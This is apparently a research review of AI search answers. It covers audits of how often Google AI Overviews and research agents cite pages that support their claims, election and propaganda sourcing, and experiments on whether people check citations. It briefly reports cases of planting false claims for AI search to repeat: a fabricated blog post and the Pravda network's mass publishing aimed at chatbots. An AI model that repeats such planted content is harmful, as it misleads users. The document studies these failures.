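| Browsing logs | What people click in ordinary use | What caused the click, or what they believed |
| Randomized change to a live product | Whether the change altered real behavior | Whether people believed something false, unless researchers also check the answers and question the users |

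An audit's result depends heavily on the questions it uses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* ran 55,393 trending searches from one location in Virginia, through a browser with no history. Just over half of the searches were about sports, and only 278 were about health. Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of the searches. Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions, which were much longer than typical searches, and got Overviews for 96.4% of them. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an ordinary user sees an Overview.

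Audit results also depend on timing, because a system can cite different pages when someone repeats a question. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, submitted the same sets of questions to three AI search products on nine consecutive days and at ten-minute intervals. In one set of 200 questions about running gear, one website received 9.5% of the citations (confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and another received 6% (4% to 8%). Because these intervals overlap, an auditor who ran the questions once could easily have ranked the sites in the wrong order. Sielinski studied which sites the products cite, not whether the sites support the answers, but an audit of support needs repeated runs for the same reason.

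In laboratory experiments, researchers choose which answers are wrong, which makes overreliance easy to measure, but the errors can be artificial. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how people check facts that an AI has extracted from science articles. All 15 of the model's own answers were right, so the researchers asked it for plausible wrong ones and substituted them for about 30% of the answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, half the answers were wrong. Good products make errors less often, and people may be less alert when errors are rare, so overreliance could be higher in real use than in the laboratory.

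The participants and stakes are also unusual. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices or crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* received £0.10 per question. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has much more reason to check, but may also be in more of a hurry.

Browsing logs record searches people make for their own purposes, but searches with and without an Overview differ in other ways. In the audit of trending searches, Google showed an Overview for 65% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. If people who ask questions tend to click less anyway, a simple comparison will overstate how much the Overview reduces clicks. For this reason, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of browsing logs, states that it can't support causal claims.

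Randomization solves that problem. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) is a registered experiment in which a browser extension leaves Google's summaries in place for one group, hides them for another, and gives a third an AI Mode version of search. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that more than 1,000 people installed the extension and were observed for two weeks. Researchers can therefore run such a test without Google's cooperation, though people willing to install a tracking extension may not be typical.

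A publisher can run an experiment on its own site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes one in which The Washington Post showed some readers an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above its ordinary search results. The experiment covered 37,561 readers between October 1 and November 7, 2024. The share of readers who got the AI answer varied from day to day. This could have skewed the comparison, because the period included a presidential election and readers who arrived on election day probably wanted different things. When the researchers adjusted for the week of each reader's first search and for earlier behavior, the results changed little.

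Clicks are hard to interpret, even in a randomized experiment. Someone who reads an AI answer and leaves may have learned what they needed or may have believed something false. A click on a source may mean that the user is checking a claim or just reading further. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which people review complete search sessions and a program learns from those reviews to recognize successful searches. But reviewers who don't check the AI answer can count a search as successful when the user was satisfied with false information.

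A search company could measure how often users believe false answers much more directly than outsiders can. It could randomly vary how answers are displayed, have experts grade a sample of the answers users saw, and then ask those users what they believed. Outsiders usually have to multiply an error rate from an audit by an acceptance rate from a laboratory study, though the two rates come from different questions and different people.

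## Whether cited pages support the answers, and whether supported answers are true

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026 differed widely on how often the cited pages supported the claims in the answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, which used trending searches, found support for 89.0% of claims. Agnoli and colleagues, who used health questions, found support for 56.7%. Only the health audit also measured whether the answers were accurate.

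### What the two audits found

Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, the trending-search audit collected 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims. For example, one Overview said that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, but its sources named other sellers. Another 4.1% of all claims conflicted with the sources. In most of these cases, a cited page contradicted the claim. One Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its cited pages explained that the mission would only loop around it. In the remaining cases, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

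Overviews contained 13 claims on average, so a rate of 11% amounts to one or two unsupported claims per answer. The sources supported every claim in 42% of Overviews and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

Agnoli and colleagues collected their Overviews between September 16 and 18, 2026, and divided them into 24,060 statements. About half of these had a checkable citation. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, and 17.8% were headings or conversational text. The remaining 10.9% could not be judged, usually because a cited page would not load. The checker judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the checkable statements. Correcting for checker error raises this to 56.7%. One Overview advised a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

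Overviews cited no pages in 17.6% of answers to high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies, and in 6.4% of answers to low-risk ones. Question length explains part of the difference. Among questions of 44 words or fewer, the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%.

Length and phrasing also help explain why Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the health questions but only 13.7% of the trending searches. The health questions averaged 44 words. In the trending-search audit, Google showed an Overview for 3.4% of two-word searches, 58% of searches with six or more words, and 84% of searches beginning with "how". Topic also matters, because Overviews appeared for 46% of searches about hobbies but only 7.5% of political searches.

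### Why the support rates differ

| | Trending searches | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55,393, mostly short | 3,611, averaging 44 words |
| Unit checked | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet |
| Compared with | Every page the Overview cites | Only the pages cited for that statement |
| Unreadable pages | Claims that depend on them count as unsupported | Statements that depend on them are left out |
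| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast, slightly lenient | HallOumi, too strict |
| Support rate | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% corrected |

Topic alone can't explain the gap. In the trending-search audit, health had the highest support rate of any topic, at 94.8%, though from only 74 Overviews. The kind of question probably matters more. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier test, featured in The New York Times, in which the same checker found 67% of statements supported on a different set of questions. Within the health audit, however, complexity made little difference. The uncorrected support rate was 52% for the simplest questions and 46% for the most complex, and limiting the sample to short, single questions raised it only from 47% to 50%.

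The audits' different rules for matching claims to pages probably explain much of the difference in their results. In the trending-search audit, a claim passed if any page cited in the Overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim did not. The typical Overview cited eight pages, so a claim had about eight chances to pass. The health audit's stricter rule is more relevant to a reader who opens the link beside a sentence expecting to find the claim there.

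Checking larger units can raise or lower the support rate. Suppose that each fact independently has an 89% chance of being supported and each sentence contains three facts. The sources would then fully support only about 70% of sentences (0.89³). But the health audit passed a bullet if at least half of its factual sentences passed, so a bullet with two such sentences would pass about 91% of the time. The overall effect depends on how long Google's bullets are.

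The treatment of unreadable pages makes the gap look smaller than it is. The trending-search audit didn't collect text from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every questionable claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Claims about weather had a similar problem, because forecasts had changed by the time the researchers fetched the cited pages. This is the main reason only 48% of climate claims passed. The health audit avoided most of these problems by leaving out statements that couldn't be settled.

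The two checkers also err in opposite directions. In a sample of 100 health statements, people judged 67 supported and HallOumi only 54. Correcting for this closes about ten points of the gap. Grok agreed with people on 98 of 100 labels and was too lenient on the other two. Only 40 of those labels counted as supported, so two mistakes among them could matter. If both claims were unsupported and the same error rate held throughout, the true unsupported rate would be about 15%.

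An unsupported rate of 5% to 15% is still far below the 43% implied by the health audit. Nobody has run both methods on the same Overviews, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the method.

Google responded to the 11% figure in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). It said that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and can go beyond the user's question by running related searches. The first point is a weak objection here because the checker received all the cited pages at once. The second may explain some of the claims that no cited page mentioned, if Google retrieved a supporting page but didn't show it, leaving the reader unable to find the source.

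### Whether Overviews cite better pages than ordinary search

The audits also appear to disagree about source quality. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* scored websites from 0 to 1 with an index that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for those on the first page of ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues found that pages cited in Overviews did slightly worse than ordinary results on four of six measures.

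Most of the disagreement comes from which ordinary results each audit used. The 0.61 average covers the whole first page, where half of the links led to platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, compared with 14% of the links in Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used only the top five results, because people seldom read further. When the trending-search audit was limited to the top five, the Overviews' advantage disappeared, with those results scoring 0.734 and the Overviews' sources 0.740. The first result alone scored 0.777. Overviews therefore cite better sites than those in the lower half of a results page, but no better than those near the top.

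The scores also measure different things. The trending-search audit gave most sites a single score, and the index left out about 40% of the links in Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages for signs of transparency, such as a named author with credentials, a disclosure of funding, and a visible date. The top search results and the Overviews' citations differed most in whether a page came from a qualified author or a recognized institution. For example, the Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the top search results but 4.7% of the Overviews' citations, while WebMD, a commercial health site, supplied 1.4% of the results and 2.0% of the citations.

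These differences are small, and transparent pages didn't clearly lead to better answers. Overviews were very slightly less accurate and complete when the pages they cited had more of one set of transparency markers, and slightly more accurate and complete when the pages did well on the other set. The trending-search audit found little relationship between the quality of an Overview's sources and whether they supported its claims. Choosing better sites may prevent some errors, but it doesn't make the model represent those sites faithfully.

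Both audits cast doubt on Google's statement that Overviews are based on top web results. Overviews cited fewer than half of the top five results for the health questions, and about 30% of the sites they cited for trending searches weren't on the first page of results. Those sites scored slightly higher than the others, so Google may have had good reasons to choose them.

### Citations in research reports written by AI agents

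AI companies also sell research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, rather than a short answer like an Overview. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions from two public benchmarks. They extracted each cited sentence from the reports and checked whether the link worked, whether the linked page was on the same topic, and whether the page supported the sentence.

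For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the share of cited sentences that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper calls this share "factual accuracy", but it measures support, because the judge only compared each sentence with the cited page. Three open models did worse overall and often failed to produce a cited report.

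Onweller and colleagues then changed the number of tool calls that two of the models could make. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as running a search.

| Maximum tool calls | Support rate, GPT-5.4 | Support rate, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models get worse at matching facts to the pages they came from as material accumulates. This complicates the view that better retrieval will solve the problem, because some builders want to replace a single search with many. A report that uses more sources could still be more useful, since it may contain facts that a shorter search would miss.

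Several choices in the study probably lowered the scores. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even those the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also failed any sentence it was uncertain about. The researchers reviewed between 50 and 100 of the judge's decisions but didn't publish its sensitivity and specificity, so readers can't correct the results. The figures for two tool calls may also rest on few citations. These problems affect the level of the scores more than the comparison between models, and they don't obviously explain why GPT-5.4 fell so much further than Claude Opus 4.6.

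Earlier audits found cruder failures. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools often guessed when they should have declined to answer, and some invented links. Software can easily detect invented links, but it is much harder for a reader to notice when a working link leads to a relevant page that doesn't contain the claim.

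### Whether supported answers are more accurate

Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points on the physicians' lists for the health questions, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The completeness score is somewhat harsh because the physicians wrote their lists with longer chatbot answers in mind. Overviews did much better on emergencies, directing people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

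For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overview made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases. Where the physicians' list included a general requirement that the answer contain no factually incorrect information, 93.4% of Overviews passed, but 28% of those that passed also made a claim the physicians had specifically warned against. An auditor who only asks a language model whether an answer contains any errors may therefore be falsely reassured.

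The 22.2% figure depends on how accurately GPT-4.1 graded the answers. If the grader checks an answer for three harmful claims and wrongly finds each one 2% of the time, it will flag about 6% of harmless answers. The true rate could therefore be lower, although the grader may also have missed some harmful claims.

Support had almost no correlation with accuracy and completeness (0.01). Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4% on the two measures combined, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the sources may be out of date, that the model may answer mostly from its training, or that Google's system may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. The experiments with planted dates showed that small models sometimes answer from memory and attach a citation, but the health audit doesn't show which explanation applies to Overviews.

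The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Overviews with citations averaged only about four checkable statements, so their support rates are crude measures, and errors by the two automatic judges would hide a modest relationship. Most of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content, which a support check can't detect. Among the shorter questions, the correlation rose to 0.06, which is statistically significant but still tiny. The result shows that a company can't use its support rate as a stand-in for the quality of its health answers. The audit compared whole answers, so it leaves open whether a supported claim is more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

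### How a faithful answer can mislead

In the health audit, omission is the most common way that supported answers mislead. Suppose a page about a weedkiller says "Apply in spring. Keep pets indoors until the lawn is dry." An Overview that says only to apply it in spring is fully supported, but a reader who follows it may let a dog onto the wet lawn and make it sick. A checker that starts from the claims in the answer will miss the omitted warning.

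A faithful answer can also repeat a poor source. NewsGuard, which rates sources (see the section on platforms), asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited an article by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and repeated its false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. A groundedness checker would pass both answers because the cited pages contain the claim. Some readers would recognize Sputnik, but few would know AmigoNews.

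Planting a false claim in AI answers can take very little effort when nobody else has written about the subject. Gadget Review's *Google's AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* describes a journalist who published a blog post claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater. Within 24 hours, Google's AI search features were repeating the claim, which no other page contradicted.

According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, aiming to influence chatbots more than human readers. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's arguments about a third of the time.

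### Partisan sites in election answers

In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in Politico Magazine of how chatbots use partisan sites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown reports the figures. The analysts asked seven chatbots about US elections, using prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer described the site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the text itself credited only a partisan site.

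ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. If the analysts divided the answers equally, each chatbot gave only 24, so the ranking between those two is unreliable. For example, Copilot's 54.2% and Gemini's 41.7% would differ by only three answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks also published far more during the period.

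NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that labels such sources. The analysts also built the prompts around topics these sites covered, so voters asking their own questions might see the sites less often. The audit counted citations, not false claims, and a partisan site can publish accurate information. The audit's most useful finding is that almost no answers described who ran the sites, information that can matter to a reader even when every sentence is true.

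Two later reports describe sites with similar effects. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT drew on a network of such sites but Google's products did not promote them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives details of that investigation. When the reporter asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories on that site were about McCann. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those tested.

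McCann's plan may well be detailed, but someone had built a news site for him, so the comparison with his opponents depended partly on who had published the most convenient pages. Checking the cited sentence wouldn't reveal this.

One person can have a similar effect. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes a Washington Post test of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI. Copilot cited it in 75% of its election answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first used voter guides from established nonprofits, but it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. An audit that finds good sources can therefore go out of date within one campaign.

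### How chatbots and search engines handle foreign propaganda

NPR and NewsGuard got more encouraging results in a July 2026 test. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" when Russia had shelled it. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access, and NPR put them to four search engines. NPR then judged the results against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

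The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 responses (7%), compared with 18 of 120 cases (15%) for the search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

That comparison depends on how NPR defined failure. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass. A chatbot failed only if its response contained no accurate challenge to the falsehood. Many of the chatbot responses that passed were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. If muddled responses counted as failures, the chatbots would have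 failed about a quarter of the time, but a fair comparison would also need to count search pages as failures when a good link sat below several false ones.

AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links, though they still debunked most of the stories. Results differed widely between products. Google's Overview appeared for all but three of the questions and usually got them right, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and failed to debunk most of the stories. NPR collected only 62 summaries, so the test gives little evidence of how often any one product fails. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed responses still offered useful context and links. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results, which may be true even of every answer that failed. The questions NPR shared with Microsoft no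 longer produce a summary.

Chatbots sometimes assessed their sources, which seems to have helped them do better. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them. On the Taiwanese petition, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts instead of audited data. Questioning whether a source is right goes beyond what a groundedness checker does. Bad sources may still have made some answers worse, because Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the responses where it failed.

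In the election audit, the same chatbots almost never identified the owners of partisan sites. One likely reason is that many pages describe Sputnik, while a new site with a local name has no such record. Fact-checkers could also refute the foreign stories because they were false, whereas a favorable article about a real candidate may contain nothing to refute.

Research by Morgan Wack and colleagues, which Abu-Fadel describes, supports this explanation. When reliable coverage was scarce, models rejected 93% of the false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that nobody had checked. Every story in the NPR test was prominent enough for NewsGuard to fact-check, so the chatbots might do worse on new or obscure falsehoods. NPR also asked its questions only in English, and the results may differ in other languages.

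Failure rates also vary with who makes the chatbot. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time, close to the rate in the NPR test, while seven Chinese ones failed 53% of the time. The Chinese chatbots' rate was higher mainly because they often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user without a correction but doesn't spread the false claim, so counting refusals as failures overstates the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

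### What would settle the question

A groundedness checker can't catch false claims that the cited sources support, so its value depends on what share of false claims are of this kind. Neither audit of Overviews measured that share. Suppose an AI product makes 1,000 claims, of which 430 are unsupported (roughly the health audit's rate) and 100 are false. If false claims are equally common among supported and unsupported claims, a perfect checker that deletes every unsupported claim removes 43 false claims and 387 true ones. If 90 of the false claims are unsupported, it removes 90 false claims and 340 true ones. The support rate is 57% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how many false claims a checker would remove.

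Researchers could find out by having experts judge each claim's truth without seeing its citation, while other people judge whether the cited page supports it. With about 100 false claims, they could estimate the share that cited pages support to within ten percentage points. If 5% of claims are false, the experts would have to judge about 2,000 claims to find that many, which is expensive but only a fiftieth of the number in the trending-search audit. The experts should also list important omissions, which a sample of claims can't include.

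Running both audits' methods on the same Overviews would show how much of the gap in support rates comes from the matching rule. Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with one the same model writes without searching, which would show whether retrieval makes the answers more accurate or mainly adds links. Outsiders could do all of this for a chosen set of questions, but to learn how often people see false answers in ordinary use, they would also need a representative sample of real searches, which only the search companies have.

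## Whether people check the sources, and whether checking protects them

People seldom open the links that come with an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a page of Google results included an AI summary, these people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when the page had no summary. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

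The 1% figure is probably slightly too low. The center collected only the first three links in each summary, so a click on a fourth link could look like a visit to an unrelated site. It also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and some results had probably changed by then. But even if the center missed two clicks for every one it counted, the rate would be only 3%.

The gap between 8% and 15% may partly reflect the kinds of search that produce summaries. The randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen avoids this problem. They report in ProMarket that an AI Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. According to PPC Land, the 1,065 participants all used Chrome on a desktop, so the effect on phones could differ.

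More recent figures show a similar pattern. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by SparkToro, an audience research company, which found that as many as 68% of American Google searches from January to April 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. That figure includes searches with no AI summary, and many searches, such as those for a weather forecast, never needed a click.

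Even people whose task is to judge an answer open few links. Ouyang and Narechania gave 12 students answers from the nine assistants they compared and asked them to evaluate each answer's accuracy, without mentioning the references. Students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the products, but the rates were low for all nine.

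### Why a missing click does not prove a missing check

A record of visited pages doesn't distinguish between the different kinds of people who don't click. Some never read the AI summary. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of adults said they ever read AI summaries, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. Others read the summary but already know enough to judge it, or look at a preview of the source without opening the page.

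Search companies have a related problem when they use clicks to judge whether a search went well. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* describes a ranking change that improved the click measures but lowered the estimated share of people who left satisfied without clicking. Another change had the opposite effect.

People can also check an answer on pages the chatbot didn't link to. *The Decision to Verify* gave 199 people six questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button for searching the web, and used a browser extension to record the pages they visited. For every one of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 people never visited one. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of those pages, so counting clicks on its links would have missed almost all the checking.

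These participants probably checked more than they would at home, because they had a search button beside every question and earned a little for each right answer. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people with Overviews didn't search more often than people without them, which may mean that few people were checking the Overview with a second search. This evidence is indirect, because Overviews can also make follow-up searches unnecessary, which could offset any extra searches made to check them. So although the 1% figure is a good guide to how often people use the links in a summary, it doesn't reliably show how often they check.

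### An experiment with right and wrong answers

Browsing records can't show whether a check would have helped, because nobody knows which answers were wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) controlled which answers were wrong and recorded what people decided. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an invented AI called Theta, which got four right and four wrong.

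Some responses contained only a one-sentence answer. Others added a paragraph of explanation, three clickable links, or both. Every participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but were told not to search the web, and they never learned how accurate Theta was.

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column gives d′, which is zero when people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

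| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Explanations made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Sources without an explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

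The negative values come from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 questions based on children's books of odd facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. Each question had only two possible answers, so most people leaned toward the wrong one before any AI was involved. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves. Adding sources raised d′ by 0.49 when the response had no explanation, and by 0.27 when it had one.

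The smaller gain is more relevant because real products almost always surround their links with text. In that comparison, sources reduced the acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, so people still accepted more than three-quarters of them. With 308 answers in each group, chance could just about explain the drop, although the researchers found no sign that sources work differently when the answer includes an explanation.

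The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and people accept its answers at the rates in the table. In every 1,000 responses with sources alone, they would accept 68 wrong answers and reject 239 right ones. Adding an explanation would lead them to accept 77 wrong answers but reject only 181 right ones. A company with an accurate product therefore has good reason to include the explanation, even though it leads people to accept more wrong answers.

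Some errors were visible without opening any sources, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference.

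### Whether opening the source made the difference

Participants opened at least one source for 25.8% of the responses that had any. A minority did most of the checking. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 did so every time.

| | Right when Theta was right | Right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response had no sources | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Had sources, opened none | 74.8% | 24.2% |
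| Had sources, opened at least one | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened no sources accepted 74.8% of right answers and 75.8% of wrong ones, so they could hardly tell them apart (d′ of about −0.03). People who opened a source could tell them apart better (d′ of about 0.57) and spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1.

This is good evidence that checking helps, but it probably overstates how much. Theta's accuracy and the presence of sources were randomized, but people chose whether to open a source. Those who did may have been more careful or already doubted the answer, and some of them would have rejected it anyway.

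The middle row of the table is also puzzling, because when Theta was wrong, people who had sources and ignored them were right 4.7 points more often than people who had none. If this difference is real, nearly half of the benefit of sources came from responses where nobody opened one. The difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking, which would help even people who don't click.

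Of the people who opened a source for a wrong AI answer, 63% still gave the wrong answer. The links were good. The researchers had taken them from Perplexity, an AI search product, and found that all were real and relevant and that most of the information was accurate. Many people presumably opened a page without finding the relevant sentence, or found it but still trusted the AI's version. A preview of the exact passage might have helped them.

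In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT on a video call. They opened sources in 63.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% in the larger study. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in nine of them. One person was working out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. They accepted ChatGPT's answer at first, then opened a source and found that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. The high rate of checking suggests that people check more when someone is watching, so even 25.8% may overstate how often people check at home.

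People rarely click links in ordinary search, which limits how many people the links can protect there. Suppose Google shows 10,000 wrong Overviews and people click a cited link on 1% of them. If each click reduces the chance of accepting the error by 12.8 percentage points, as the experiment suggests, the clicks stop about 13 people from accepting it. Even if every click exposed the error, they would stop only 100. To protect more people, links would have to change how people think before they click or prompt them to check elsewhere.

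### Why citations also make answers more convincing

Two other experiments seem to contradict these results. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults search answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine public issues, such as gun control and vaccines for adults. Some people saw the answers with reference links, which were either valid or invalid (for example, broken or invented). People who saw links trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them with a friend, and it made no difference whether the links were valid.

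Links clearly increased trust on only three of the nine issues (inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI). They had more effect on people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. Li and Aral call this effect a "veneer of rigor" and worry that it leads people to trust inaccurate information.

Their experiment varied the links but kept the text of the answer the same, so someone could trust an answer with a broken link without believing anything false. The study shows that people respond to the presence of a link without noticing its quality, but not that they accept more wrong answers as a result.

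In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which were relevant search results for some people and random links from previous participants' questions for others.

Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citation. They conclude that random citations raise trust too, but their figures support this only weakly. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. The ratings varied so much that a gain this small could easily be chance.

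Participants checked 9.8% of the cited answers, where checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. People who checked trusted the answer less, but it isn't clear whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already doubted the answer. When people checked random citations, they trusted those answers no more than answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address didn't reduce their trust in later answers.

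Most of the conflict between these studies comes from what they measured. Li and Aral asked people for their opinion of an answer, as did Ding and colleagues, while Kim and colleagues also recorded whether people adopted it. Ratings rose in the Kim experiment too. When Theta was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4. Yet people accepted 10 percentage points fewer of these wrong answers. With ratings alone, the researchers would probably have concluded that sources make overreliance worse.

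Source quality explains some of the rest. The links in the Kim experiment usually led to a page with the right answer, so opening one could correct a mistake, which a broken link or a random page can't do. None of the three experiments tested how people decide when a wrong answer comes with bad links, where citations seem most likely to do harm. The audits suggest that this case is common, since cited pages often don't support the answer.

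### When the page repeats the mistake

A good link can also lead to a page that is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who visited more ordinary web pages were no more likely to get the right answer. The questions were difficult because sources disagreed or a similar but wrong answer was better known. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Researchers reported this in bottlenose dolphins in 2001 and in Asian elephants in 2006, but the elephant study became more famous, and several pages call it the first. If a chatbot wrongly answers "elephants", a quick search may well find a page that agrees.

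Checking therefore seems to work when the page contradicts the AI, as in the Kim experiment, and to do little when the page contains the same error. It can even make matters worse, because a second source that agrees gives the person more reason to be confident. Many participants in *The Decision to Verify* said they looked for agreement between sources, which is usually sensible but fails when the AI took its mistake from the same pages.

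People who consulted other AI tools answered more accurately, but a given person did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools. People who use several AI tools may be better at this kind of task, so the result doesn't show that asking a second chatbot is a good check.

Half the participants used a version of the chatbot with a warm tone and emojis, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used a neutral version. The tone made no clear difference to how often people checked the sources, so it seems to have influenced what they did when the sources conflicted.

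### Answers about videos

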